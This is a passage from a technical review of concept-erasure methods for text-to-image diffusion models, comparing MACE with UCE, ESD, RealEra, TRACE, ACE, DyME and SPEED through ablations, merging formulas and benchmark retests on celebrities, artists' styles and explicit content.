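Lu and colleagues tested the key and value adapters separately, using the same 100 celebrities and face detector as for the closed-form edit. The harmonic mean here combines the results for erased and retained faces.

| Adapters trained | Steps | Erased faces still recognised (%) | Retained faces recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72 | 80.54 | 83.77 |
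| Values only | 1 | 15.39 | 82.37 | 83.48 |
| Values only | 3 | 14.46 | 81.70 | 83.58 |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72 | 80.45 | 83.73 |
| Values only | 10 | 10.47 | 77.81 | 83.26 |
| Values only | 25 | 3.28 | 62.74 | 76.11 |
| Values only | 50 | 0.77 | 38.65 | 55.63 |
| Keys and values | 50 | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

Training only the values for five steps gives almost exactly the same result as training the keys for 50. After 50 steps on the values, the erased people have almost disappeared, but so have more than half of the people who should have stayed. This is consistent with the loss acting on the values indirectly, since any change to the image that draws attention away from the name lowers the loss, even if it spoils other people's faces.

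It is harder to explain why adding value adapters to the key adapters improved the retained faces from 81 to 85 per cent, when value adapters alone did so much damage. The key adapters may bring the attention down quickly. Because the loss is squared, its gradient would then shrink, and the value adapters would stop changing before they did much harm. The sizes of the trained adapters would show whether this happens, but Lu and colleagues report only the face counts.

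### Merging a hundred adapters

Training produces 100 adapters, each meant to suppress one person, but the developer wants a single model. Lu and colleagues avoid training the concepts one after another, because each new erasure tends to undo earlier ones, or all in the same weights, because the concepts interfere with one another.

Combining the adapters by adding their weight changes can suppress celebrities who should stay, because each adapter also responds a little to names it was not trained on. Suppose every adapter suppresses its own celebrity with strength 1 and every other celebrity with strength 0.05, all in roughly the same direction. With 100 adapters, an erased celebrity is suppressed with strength 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 and a celebrity who should stay with strength 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the model suppresses almost everyone.

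Averaging the adapters divides both numbers by 100. This keeps the total change from growing with the number of concepts, but the two kinds of celebrity are still nearly indistinguishable. *Z-Erase* (2026) nevertheless merges its adapters by a weighted average because it found that plain addition often erases too much and damages the model's general knowledge.

*IterIS* (2024), which deals with merging LoRA adapters in general, traces the problem to the assumption, made whenever adapters are summed, that their inputs spread evenly in every direction. Real inputs rarely do. Celebrity names are probably a bad case, because they all name famous people and appear in similar prompts. A better approach is to record each adapter's outputs on its actual inputs and look for one matrix that produces the same outputs.

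MACE's merging step follows this approach. It takes the embeddings of each target phrase, passes them through the edited projection plus that phrase's own adapter, and treats the outputs as the correct answers. Write e_ij for the embeddings belonging to concept i, ΔW_i for its adapter, W for the original projection and W′ for the edited one. The merged projection W* minimises

Σ_i Σ_j ‖W*e_ij − (W′ + ΔW_i)e_ij‖² + λ₂ Σ_j ‖W*p_j − W p_j‖²

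The first sum is small when W* maps Bill Clinton's name as Clinton's adapter would and Elon Musk's name as Musk's adapter would. The second is small when W* maps the preserved words p_j as the original model did. Lu and colleagues set λ₂ to the same value as the preservation weight in the first stage. They describe the e_ij as surrounding words when defining the formula's symbols, but as target phrases when explaining the method. The second description makes more sense because the adapters are meant to change how the model treats the name.

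As in the first stage, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly. Let E_i be the sum of e_ij e_ijᵀ for concept i, let P be λ₂ times the sum of p_j p_jᵀ, and let N be P plus all the E_i. Then

W* = W′ + [Σ_i ΔW_i E_i + (W − W′)P] N⁻¹

Each adapter is multiplied by its own E_i, so it contributes mainly in the directions that its concept's embeddings use, whereas in a plain sum every adapter acts in full on every word. The term (W − W′)P pulls the preserved words back towards their original keys and values, which can repair some of the damage that the first stage did to them.

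*Mosaic* (2026) compared another method with the same merging rule, applied to the linear weights of a diffusion transformer. This part of MACE therefore does not depend on a U-Net.

As in the first stage, a single matrix usually cannot meet all these requirements. It can match freely chosen outputs for at most 768 independent embeddings, and a hundred names in a range of prompts can easily produce more than that. Shared names also cause conflicts. If "a portrait of Bill Clinton" is in the first sum and "a portrait of Bill Murray" is in the second, the same embedding of "Bill" has two different target outputs, and the formula gives a compromise between them.

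Lu and colleagues report that the harmonic mean drops noticeably as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100, and they expect this to be an obstacle to erasing thousands. *DyME* (2025) argues that interference will keep growing in any method that builds all its erasures into one model, and proposes choosing the adapters at the time of use. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it is less useful for a model that people download, because they could leave the adapters out.

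### What each component contributes

The main ablation also uses the 100 celebrities. Every edited version in it includes the first stage.

| Version | Erased faces still recognised (%) | Retained faces recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Closed-form edit alone | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| Edit, with adapters summed | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
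| Edit, with adapters merged in closed form | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| Full method, with timestep sampling | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The edit alone and the summed adapters have almost the same harmonic mean, but the edit erases too little and the summed adapters erase too much. With the adapters summed, the detector recognises almost none of the people meant to be erased, and it also misses two thirds of the people it should still find.

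The near-total erasure is a little odd, because the adapter weights in Lu and colleagues' formula for this version add up to 1. With 100 equally weighted adapters, each would have only a hundredth of its strength. The result looks more like the excessive erasure that *Z-Erase* describes for plain addition. Very similar adapters could also produce it, since averaging preserves whatever they have in common.

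Merging in closed form raises the recognition of retained faces from 32 to 62 per cent, but almost a fifth of the erased faces reappear. This more selective but somewhat weaker erasure is expected, because the merge is a compromise between 100 adapters and a list of words to preserve.

Timestep sampling is the only addition that improves both figures, raising recognition of retained faces by 23 points and lowering that of erased faces by 14. The argument about the two Bills predicts the better selectivity. The stronger erasure may come from concentrating the training, since sampling timesteps evenly would put only about 10 of the 50 training steps between timesteps 200 and 400, compared with 43 under MACE's distribution.

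This test also favours timestep sampling because many names in the erased group overlap with names in the retained group. For example, the erased group includes Emma Stone and Paul Walker, and the retained group includes Emma Roberts and Paul Wesley. According to Lu and colleagues, the gain would be smaller for unrelated concepts.

The detector recognises retained faces about as often after the full method as after the edit alone. The adapters therefore appear to do most of the erasing with almost no further damage to other people's faces. But all the retained celebrities were on the preservation list, so this result does not show what happens to celebrities who were not listed.

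No version in the table trains the adapters without the closed-form edit, so the results don't show how much the edit adds to the final 89.78, or whether the adapters would be enough on their own. The argument about attention shifting to the end-of-text tokens implies that they would do worse alone, which would be simple to test.

The value-only runs also cast doubt on how much the adapters contribute to erasure. The detector recognised 68 per cent of the erased faces after the edit alone and 15 per cent after one training step. The adapters start with no effect, and one step at the learning rate of 0.0001 that Lu and colleagues use for celebrities should barely change them. Two more steps lowered recognition by only one point. The merging formula does not explain the first drop either, because with adapters close to zero it returns a blend of the edited and original projections, which should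 erase less than the edit alone.

More likely, the two runs used different settings. Lu and colleagues remark that the edit stops erasing the concept when they prioritize preservation, so the 68 per cent may come from a weaker edit than the one in the full method. In that case, the closed-form edit would do most of the erasing, and training the adapters would account only for the fall from about 15 per cent to 4. Running the full method with untrained adapters would show whether this is right.

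## Erasure quality against single-stage methods

When Lu and colleagues introduced MACE, they compared it with UCE, which uses only a closed-form edit, and with ESD and several other methods that either train the model or steer it during generation. MACE performed best overall on all four tasks. In a later independent retest, MACE still erased many concepts well, but it damaged related concepts that UCE left largely intact.

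### Ten everyday objects

Lu and colleagues first erased ten object classes, each from its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to test every class in the same way as "airplane" and averaged the ten results.

| Method | Erased object still recognised (%) | Synonyms still recognised (%) | Other nine objects recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 | – |
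| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 82.56 | 96.73 | 6.13 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 97.32 | 76.91 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 | 83.69 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 | 85.48 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 | 92.61 |

UCE and ESD-u have similar overall scores but opposite weaknesses. UCE hardly affects other objects, but almost a quarter of the images made from synonyms still show the erased object. ESD-u handles synonyms better but loses about an eighth of the other objects. MACE erases more thoroughly than either and preserves other objects almost as well as UCE.

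Most of MACE's lead over UCE comes from two classes, "airplane" and "truck". UCE scores only 64 and 70 on them, because about half the images made from their synonyms still show the object. Over the other eight classes, MACE averages 92.5 and UCE 90.1, and UCE is slightly ahead on "cat".

Tuning may explain part of MACE's remaining lead. The rival methods ran with their developers' recommended settings, while Lu and colleagues set MACE's preservation weight separately for each object. If they chose the weights using these same scores, MACE had an advantage that someone erasing a new object would not have.

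The specificity column is also an average, so serious damage to a single neighbouring class may not be obvious from it. With "automobile" erased, average recognition of the other nine classes fell from 98.95 to 95.18 per cent under MACE. One class, such as "truck", could account for the whole drop if about a third of its images were no longer recognised.

Forget-Me-Not suppresses attention without a closed-form edit beforehand, which makes it the method in these tests most similar to MACE's second stage alone. Its poor result is therefore relevant to whether MACE needs its first stage. However, Forget-Me-Not also lacks MACE's masks and timestep sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit.

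### A hundred celebrities and a hundred artists

For celebrities, Lu and colleagues erased 1, 5, 10 and then 100 people, and checked each time whether a face detector could still recognise 100 others. They did not test synonyms here, so the harmonic mean has only two terms:

H = 2 / [1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s]

Acc_e is the detector's accuracy on the erased people, and Acc_s is its accuracy on the others. With 100 people erased, MACE scored 89.78, which was higher than every other method compared but lower than its own score with 10 people erased.

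UCE's images of the other celebrities deteriorated rapidly once the list of erased people grew beyond ten. ESD removed the people, but often generated images with no face instead of somebody else's.

The artistic-style test uses CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. The score should be low for 100 erased artists and high for 100 retained ones, and the overall result is the difference between the two.

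To check ordinary images, Lu and colleagues also generated pictures from 30,000 MS-COCO captions and calculated their CLIP score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower value is better.

| Method | CLIP score, retained artists | CLIP score, erased artists | Difference | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
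|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.90 | 29.63 | – | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 21.21 | 20.89 | 0.32 | 29.52 | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 19.55 | 19.66 | −0.11 | 27.76 | 17.07 |
| UCE | 25.70 | 21.31 | 4.39 | 19.17 | 77.72 |
| MACE | 28.58 | 22.59 | 5.99 | 29.51 | 12.71 |

Both versions of ESD lowered the scores of retained artists as much as those of erased ones, so they seem to have removed artists' styles in general. UCE lowered the scores of erased artists more than those of retained ones, but it badly degraded ordinary images. Its FID rose to 77.72, and its CLIP score was 19.17, so many pictures probably had little to do with their captions. MACE erased the 100 styles slightly less thoroughly than the other methods, but it barely affected the retained artists.

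UCE probably collapsed because it was given too few concepts to preserve. When discussing the same problem with celebrities, Lu and colleagues note that UCE preserved only 100 concepts. MACE's stored sums also cover the words of MS-COCO captions. A longer preservation list might therefore have prevented UCE's collapse.

The FID test also favours MACE, because the captions come from the same collection as the words that MACE's edit preserves. A good FID on these captions is weak evidence about words that rarely appear in them.

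### Explicit content

Lu and colleagues erased the phrases "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", then ran the 4,703 I2P prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate images, through each model. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, made 743 detections in images from the original model, 182 in those from UCE, 123 in those from ESD-u and 111 in those from MACE. It still made 586 in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered the training data.

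MACE's lead over ESD-u is small and depends on which body parts are counted. The total includes armpits, bellies and feet. MACE had twice as many detections of feet as ESD-u, and excluding them widens its lead, with 72 detections to ESD-u's 104. But ESD-u had fewer detections of genitalia, 5 to MACE's 9. Developers would most want to remove this category, but the difference is too small to mean much.

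MACE also had the lowest CLIP score on ordinary captions of all the methods in this test, 29.41 against 31.34 for the original model, so its pictures matched their captions less well. They still looked like photographs, as its FID was slightly better than the original's. Lu and colleagues consider this acceptable because neither measure changes consistently after such fine-tuning. But the CLIP score fell by nearly the same amount in the test on artists' styles, which suggests that MACE regularly weakens the match between pictures and captions.

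### A retest on 33 concepts

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested MACE, UCE, ESD and four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased ten celebrities, ten artists' styles and ten cartoon or game characters, each from a separate copy of the model. They also used each method to make a single model meant to avoid nudity, violence and disturbing content. They left out everyday objects because they considered it unrealistic to remove something as general as a car.

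Their measure of efficacy is the share of images that still show the erased concept. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept, so the test covers far more situations than "a photo of" followed by a name. The detector depends on the concept:

- For celebrities, it is the face detector that Lu and colleagues used.
- For unsafe content, it is Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images of any kind.
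- For styles and characters, a vision-language model compares each image with three from the original model.

Moon and colleagues measure specificity with a score they call pinpoint-ness. They take the 100 words in WordNet, a dictionary database, that are closest to the erased concept by CLIP similarity. They then generate ten images of each word and report the share of images that show what the word names. Even the original model scores only 48 to 70 per cent, so a method's score is meaningful only when compared with the original model's.

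CLIP selects these words automatically, and some may be so close to the target that a good erasure should affect them. A perfect method therefore might not match the original model's score.

| Erased concepts | Measure (%) | Original | UCE | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Images still showing the concept | 62.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| | Related words drawn correctly | 48.2 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 24.1 |
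| Artists' styles | Images still showing the concept | 63.8 | 36.3 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| | Related words drawn correctly | 69.8 | 69.6 | 38.4 | 46.9 |
| Characters | Images still showing the concept | 68.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| | Related words drawn correctly | 57.8 | 50.3 | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| Unsafe content | Images still showing the concept | 64.7 | 60.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| | Related words drawn correctly | 60.9 | 57.1 | 12.4 | 13.3 |

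These figures come from the paper's main results. Its appendix gives the related-word scores for celebrities and styles the other way round, so one of the two tables is mislabeled. The methods rank in the same order in both categories, so the mistake doesn't affect the comparison.

MACE preserved more related words than ESD in every category, though by less than a point for unsafe content. It erased celebrities more thoroughly than ESD but styles less thoroughly. The two methods erased characters and unsafe content about equally well.

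UCE preserved more related words than MACE in every category. It also erased celebrities and characters at least as well, so MACE's extra training brought no visible benefit there. The training did help erase styles, which still appeared in more than a third of UCE's images, and unsafe content, where UCE changed very little.

Small differences between the methods' scores for characters and styles may be due to the detector. In a check on images with known content, it missed about a sixth of the characters and styles present. The character scores of 3.4, 4.7 and 5.0 per cent are therefore too close to rank the methods.

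MACE did better when the prompt named the erased concept along with other things. One prompt describes Ariana Grande in a black jumpsuit, in front of a city skyline with a hot air balloon. Moon and colleagues checked how many of the other items still appeared. With characters erased, MACE generated 59 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent for the original model and 55 per cent for both UCE and ESD. With celebrities erased, it generated 54 per cent, compared with the original model's 56. These results are reassuring because MACE's first stage deliberately changes how the model processes the words around the erased concept.

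Rewording the prompts generally did not bring the erased concepts back. MACE ranked second of the seven methods against prompts optimised to recover a concept, but sixth on translated prompts, mainly because of its results on unsafe content.

### Nudity, violence and disturbing content

MACE suppressed nudity less well than ESD. On prompts for nudity alone, Q16 flagged 51.5 per cent of the original model's images, 51.4 per cent of UCE's, 39.9 per cent of MACE's and 22.2 per cent of ESD's. MACE matched ESD on the combined score for unsafe content only because it suppressed disturbing content much better, with 24 per cent of its images flagged against 44 per cent of ESD's.

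This reverses the order of MACE and ESD-u that Lu and colleagues found for explicit content. Moon and colleagues also used the I2P prompts, so different prompts do not explain the reversal. On these prompts, Q16 flagged 33.9 per cent of the original model's images and 27.4 per cent of MACE's, a drop of about a fifth. In the earlier test, MACE cut NudeNet's detections by 85 per cent.

Much of the gap probably comes from the detectors. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Q16 also flags violence and other disturbing material. In tests by I2P's creators, Q16 flagged 37.2 per cent of images made from the I2P prompts, whereas NudeNet detected nudity with more than 50 per cent confidence in only 2.8 per cent. MACE may therefore remove visible nudity much more reliably than it removes other offensive content.

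MACE's model for unsafe content also lost many harmless concepts. In ten attempts at each, it drew a recognisable baby once and a photograph three times, but never a doll or a machine. UCE's model drew babies, dolls and machines in all ten attempts.

The difference is not due to chance. For the conference version of the benchmark, Moon and colleagues repeated the tests on unsafe content with five random seeds. On average, unsafe content appeared in 34.2 per cent of MACE's images, 60.4 per cent of UCE's and 64.7 per cent of the original model's. MACE drew 12.6 per cent of the related words correctly, UCE 55.0 per cent and the original model 58.9 per cent. The standard deviations for these three models were all below 2 percentage points.

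The damage extended to images generated from ordinary MS-COCO captions. Moon and colleagues scored these images with ImageReward, a model that predicts how well people would think an image fits its prompt. The average score was 0.17 for the original model, 0.19 for UCE, −0.28 for ESD and −1.40 for MACE.

The same model's FID is uncertain. It is 22.2 in the main results, clearly worse than the original model's 13.2, but 13.3 in the appendix. The 13.3 may be a copying error, since it matches MACE's average over all concepts elsewhere in the paper.

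Moon and colleagues' test setup may explain part of this failure. They trained MACE on its original words for explicit content and on a second word list from another method. Lu and colleagues had used a preservation weight of only 0.0000007 for four phrases. If that weight stayed the same, a longer list would add erasure terms to the formula but leave the preservation terms unchanged, making the edit more aggressive. A higher weight would probably have preserved more harmless concepts but erased less.

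### Which neighbours suffer

Over-erasure also affected models from which Moon and colleagues had removed only one character or person. With Pikachu erased, MACE produced recognisable bananas in four of ten attempts, compared with eight for the original model and six for UCE. In the paper's example, MACE's banana was the wrong colour, as if yellow had been erased along with Pikachu. With Mickey Mouse erased, MACE, UCE and ESD never produced Minnie Mouse.

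The results for Taylor Swift separate the methods more clearly. After erasing her, MACE drew Hillary Clinton in one of ten attempts and a rapper in two. UCE drew them in eight and six, and the original model in eight and ten. With only ten images per word, a difference of one or two could easily be luck, but the gaps between MACE and the other two are much larger.

MACE had done far better at sparing other celebrities in the original tests, probably mainly because all 100 of them were on its preservation list. The retest used words chosen without regard to any list. A developer can list a hundred people to protect but not everything a user might ask for.

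It is unclear which stage of MACE causes the damage. UCE's small losses show that a closed-form edit need not harm related words much, but MACE's first stage targets different words, so it could still be responsible, as could the adapters. Moon and colleagues tested only the complete method. Measuring pinpoint-ness after each stage would show how much damage each one causes.

Testing only close neighbours may also miss some of the damage. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) call unintended harm to related concepts "interference" and argue that researchers have measured it poorly. They criticise an earlier study for assuming that only similar concepts are harmed and for measuring similarity with a pretrained network that has its own biases. Pinpoint-ness has the same limitation because it uses CLIP to determine which words are related.

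Benitez Pereira and colleagues propose choosing a set of concepts, erasing each one from a separate copy of the model and generating images of every concept with every copy. They show, for example, that erasing George W. Bush with a method called SPARE damaged images of Tony Blair but left Arnold Schwarzenegger intact. The same test on MACE and UCE would show whether MACE's extra damage is limited to closely related concepts. The results for unsafe content suggest that it isn't, because a machine has no obvious connection with nudity or violence.

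### Computing cost

Moon and colleagues report that MACE took 137 minutes to erase one celebrity on a single A6000 graphics card, while ESD took 106 minutes and UCE about six seconds. MACE needed about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 19 for ESD and 7 for UCE.

Training the adapters probably takes little of that time, since their 50 steps would take under a minute at Forget-Me-Not's pace. The 137 minutes include preparing the data, which for MACE means generating images, making masks and possibly calculating the MS-COCO sums. Those sums can be reused, so later erasures might be faster.

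For a company about to release a model, two hours on one GPU is trivial compared with the compute used to train the model. The run time matters more to someone who has to erase new concepts every day, or who wants to try many preservation weights before choosing one.

### Which gains hold up

Moon and colleagues ranked the seven methods on nine measures, including computing time, and averaged the ranks. UCE came first with 2.8 and MACE sixth with 4.9, behind ESD at 4.0. This ranking places MACE lower than most of the underlying results do. On eight of the nine measures, unsafe content makes up a quarter of the average, although it covers only 3 of the 33 concepts. Without that category, MACE would rise from fifth to first on FID and from seventh to fifth on how well images match ordinary captions.

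MACE's clearest advantage over ESD is that it preserves more of the content that should remain. It did so in the original tests on objects and artists and, by smaller margins, in all four categories of the retest. The evidence that MACE erases more thoroughly than ESD is weaker, because ESD was better at removing artists' styles and nudity in the retest.

In the retest, MACE erased artists' styles and unsafe content better than UCE, which is weak on both. But MACE also over-erased, and erasing unsafe content left the model barely usable for ordinary prompts. UCE is the better choice for erasing a single celebrity or character.

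The best reason to choose MACE over UCE is to erase many concepts at once. UCE broke down when erasing 100 artists and MACE did not, but the evidence comes only from Lu and colleagues. The retest erased celebrities, styles and characters one at a time, so it neither supports nor contradicts their result.

More comparable results are starting to appear. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) released *eval-unlearn*, a software library with a public leaderboard that runs twelve erasure methods, including MACE, UCE and ESD, through the same tests. They built it because published results used different datasets, measures and settings, which made them hard to compare. The leaderboard covers only nudity so far, and measures of compute use are still to come.

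## Later methods that change or drop the fine-tuning stage

Lu and colleagues never tested MACE's training stage without the closed-form edit, so it remained unclear whether the method needs both. Several later methods keep two stages but change what each one does, and their ablations help answer this question. Other methods drop the training entirely. In their developers' tests, the best of these preserve related concepts better than MACE, and one erases a hundred people from a model in seconds.

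### RealEra: erasing a concept and its neighbours

A user can ask for an airplane without using the word or any of its synonyms. In *RealEra*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) erased "airplane" with MACE, but the prompt "Antonov An-225 Mriya stunning take off from the airport" still produced an airplane. They report that Tom Cruise can similarly reappear with the prompt "A still of Mission Impossible".

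RealEra assumes that related names have embeddings close to the concept's, so it adds shifts to the concept's embedding and erases the shifted copies too. Each shift has a random direction and a random length up to a fixed limit, and RealEra keeps only copies whose cosine similarity to the original falls within a set range. It also samples points further from the concept and adds them to the preservation list, so that the erasure does not spread beyond the concept's neighbourhood.

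The closed-form step minimises the same expression as UCE. The concept and its shifted copies go into the erasure sum, and the outer points go into the preservation sum. Unlike MACE's first stage, this step is meant to change how the model processes the concept's name.

The training stage ignores attention maps and needs no masks. It trains a LoRA adapter to make the model predict the same noise for the erased concept as the original model predicts for a substitute:

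‖ε_new(z_t, t, p) − ε_frozen(z_t, t, p*)‖²

Here p is a prompt containing the concept, p* is the same prompt with the substitute in its place, and z_t is a noisy version of an image generated from p*. On every other step, the program uses a shifted copy of the concept and adds a term that keeps the prediction for an outer point at its old value. This loss acts on the content of the picture, whereas MACE's loss acts only on attention.

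On the ten everyday objects, RealEra's harmonic mean was 93.85 and MACE's was 92.61. RealEra erased more thoroughly, with 5.7 per cent of erased objects still recognised, compared with 8.5 per cent for MACE. However, it preserved only 95.9 per cent of the other objects, compared with 97.4 per cent for MACE, and of the nine methods in the results table only ESD-u preserved fewer. These results contradict the abstract's claim of better specificity than earlier methods.

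RealEra also had fewer nudity detections than MACE, 93 compared with 111. Most of the drop was in detections of bellies and male chests, while detections of female breasts rose from 16 to 23.

The ablation, which erases "automobile", is more informative about the two stages.

| Version | Erased object still recognised (%) | Synonyms still recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
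|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit alone | 3.42 | 22.68 | 98.85 | 89.84 |
| Adding LoRA training | 3.41 | 22.20 | 98.87 | 90.03 |
| Adding shifted copies | 1.90 | 3.18 | 88.21 | 94.17 |
| Adding outer points (full method) | 1.93 | 4.82 | 97.54 | 96.91 |

The training added only 0.2 points, and almost all the remaining gain came from the shifted copies and outer points. But RealEra uses these in both stages, and no version uses them with the closed-form edit alone. If such a version scored close to 96.91, RealEra would not need its training stage.

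### TRACE: training on the late denoising steps

Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, also starts by editing how the model reads the name. Let e be the embedding of the name and u a neutral embedding. The edit adds this matrix to each key and value projection W:

ΔW = (W u − W e) eᵀ / ‖e‖²

Multiplying by e gives (W + ΔW)e = W u, so the name now has the neutral token's key and value. The edit also shifts the output for any other word x in proportion to eᵀx, and the formula has no preservation term to limit this shift. Carter instead scales down the whole update by a factor chosen on validation data.

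The paper includes a proof that a concept disappears completely if its name has the same keys and values as a neutral token in every layer. Lu and colleagues' puppy test is a counterexample. The proof doesn't account for residual information in the embeddings of the words after the name. Replacing "airplane" with a neutral word would change those embeddings too, but the edit leaves them unchanged.

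Carter usually takes u from the end-of-text token, on the grounds that it represents an empty concept. But in CLIP this token encodes information from the prompt before it, so it is neutral only if that prompt does not contain the concept.

The second stage trains one LoRA adapter per concept, usually for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. To produce a reference, the original model starts denoising with the ordinary prompt, then switches partway through to a prompt that leaves the concept out or steers away from it. The adapter learns to follow this reference, while other loss terms keep unrelated pictures close to the originals. The switch is meant to preserve the layout, which forms early, and change the details that make the concept recognisable.

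MACE favours late timesteps for a similar reason, and TRACE has the same limitation. TRACE merges the adapter into the weights, so the adapter acts at every timestep, including those before the switch. TRACE's mathematical result that late edits leave the early steps unchanged therefore does not apply to the merged model.

When erasing several concepts, TRACE trains their adapters together but updates each adapter only on prompts for its own concept. An extra loss applies to prompts that name two erased concepts, such as a cat and a dog. Without this loss, one of the two still appeared for about 10 per cent of such prompts.

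In Carter's test, TRACE scored 85.6 for erasing objects and 92.3 for erasing celebrities, while MACE scored 79.3 and 86.5. MACE's object score is much lower than in Lu and colleagues' test, but Carter used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a different image classifier and a different set of objects.

TRACE's ablation tests training without the closed-form edit, a comparison that MACE's ablation lacks. Removing the edit lowered TRACE's object score from 85.6 to 81.2 and raised the share of explicit prompts that produced nudity from 2 to 5 per cent. Training alone therefore achieved most of the result and scored higher than the full version of MACE. This is only indirect evidence about MACE, because its first stage edits the surrounding words instead of the name. Carter gives no score for TRACE's closed-form edit on its own.

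The abstract also presents TRACE as better than EraseAnything, a method built for FLUX, but neither results table includes EraseAnything. Carter gives two figures for it in the text, apparently from Stable Diffusion 1.5. EraseAnything let through 4 per cent of the explicit prompts, compared with 2 per cent for TRACE, and 60 per cent of its images for erased celebrities still contained a face, compared with 58 per cent for TRACE. Carter gives no figures for FLUX, saying only that TRACE matched EraseAnything on some of the explicit prompts.

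### ACE: a gate followed by adversarial training

*ACE* (Carter, 2025) replaces the first stage with a gate on the concept's tokens. The gate multiplies each entry of these tokens' keys and values by 1 − g, with a separate g for each entry. Setting g to 1 removes the entry, and setting it to 0 leaves it unchanged. Carter computes g with a formula that compares the attention output for the concept with the output for a neutral prompt, but omits the derivation.

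The second stage adjusts the gates, the text embedding of the concept's name and some normalisation parameters in the U-Net over 100 to 200 training steps. It is adversarial in that the training prompts include ways a user might get round the erasure, such as GPT-4's description of a car as "a four-wheeled motorized vehicle". The loss penalises images in which a classifier detects the concept, or pulls them towards the image for a neutral prompt. The abstract describes the gate as a low-rank adaptation, but the method section describes training gate vectors, not LoRA matrices.

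If the gate applies only to the tokens of the name, it does nothing when the prompt describes a car without naming it, so any protection must come from the other trained parameters. The program also has to find the name in each prompt, which makes the gate a separate component that someone with a copy of the model could remove. Carter suggests that the gate could serve as a switch.

The reported results are hard to check because the paper's references to its results tables are broken. The text gives an object score of 94.2, with recognition rates of 1.5 per cent for erased objects, about 5 per cent for synonyms and 96.7 per cent for other objects. Putting these rates into the score's formula gives about 97. The introduction also reports lower success rates for RECORD, an attack that searches for prompts that recover the erased concept, but the results section has no figures for it.

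In ACE's ablation on 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised 15 per cent of the erased people after the gate alone and 1.2 per cent after the full method. When training left out the indirect descriptions, the figure was 8 per cent. Carter also tried training all the U-Net's weights without a gate, which made the model unusable. That result supports starting with a closed-form step, but training every weight is much riskier than training only a small adapter, as TRACE does.

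Carter reports that ACE's training takes about five seconds per concept on an A100. If so, dropping such short training has to be justified by quality as well as speed. But the paper has internal inconsistencies and missing tables, so it is weak evidence about either.

### Interference between merged concepts

*DyME* measures how quickly interference grows when all the erasures are made in one model. The paper erases between 5 and 20 classes of everyday objects and tests whether the model can still draw 50 other classes. The unedited model's images of those 50 classes are recognisable 90.5 per cent of the time.

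| Method | 5 classes erased | 10 erased | 15 erased | 20 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 67.13 | 35.47 | 10.83 | 5.22 |
| MACE | 78.29 | 46.63 | 38.20 | 14.66 |
| SPM | 87.30 | 88.07 | 84.90 | 90.12 |

The figures are the percentage of other objects still recognised. SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, avoided the collapse, but its erasures weakened as more classes were erased. Its images of otters were recognisable 15 per cent of the time with 5 classes erased and 67.5 per cent with 20.

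MACE's result is surprisingly poor given how well it preserved other celebrities after erasing 100, but those celebrities were on its preservation list. *DyME* ran the competing methods with their default settings, so the 50 other object classes probably weren't on that list.

DyME activates only the adapters that a prompt needs. During training, it penalises adapters that change the cross-attention output in similar directions, so that several can work together. On prompts naming two erased objects, DyME's harmonic mean was 82 with these penalties and 65 without them, while MACE scored 42. On prompts naming five, DyME scored 40 and MACE 20.

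DyME preserves exactly as many other objects as the unedited model, because no adapter is active when the prompt contains no erased concept. But DyME has to detect which concepts are in the prompt, and the test prompts name them explicitly. For a prompt about the An-225, it would have to identify the An-225 as an airplane before it could activate the right adapter.

*DyME* includes no comparison with methods that use only a closed-form edit, so its results do not show whether such methods suffer the same interference.

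### SPEED: leaving preserved words exactly as they were

UCE and MACE trade off erasure against preservation. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead require the edit to leave the preserved words exactly unchanged. They argue that this makes a training stage unnecessary, even for erasing many concepts.

Put the embeddings of the preserved words into the columns of a matrix C₀. A weight change Δ has no effect on them if ΔC₀ = 0. To guarantee this, SPEED finds every direction at right angles to all the preserved embeddings. These directions form the null space, and a matrix P projects any vector onto it. SPEED then uses ΔP as the weight change and minimises

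‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − W C*‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The columns of C₁ are the embeddings of the erased names, and the columns of C* are their substitutes. The second term keeps the edit small. No preservation term is needed because P maps every preserved embedding to zero.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows this limitation. The preserved words were a plain "runway" at (1, 0) and "wing" at (0, 1), which together span the plane. The null space therefore contains only the zero vector, so SPEED could change nothing. If "wing" is no longer preserved, the matrix [1 0; 0 0] maps the airplane-tainted "runway" from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and leaves the plain "runway" unchanged, but it also maps "wing" to (0, 0), removing it completely.

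Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, and each independent embedding on the preservation list leaves one fewer for the edit. When the list is long, the program has to include directions in which the preserved embeddings have small components, so preservation is no longer exact.

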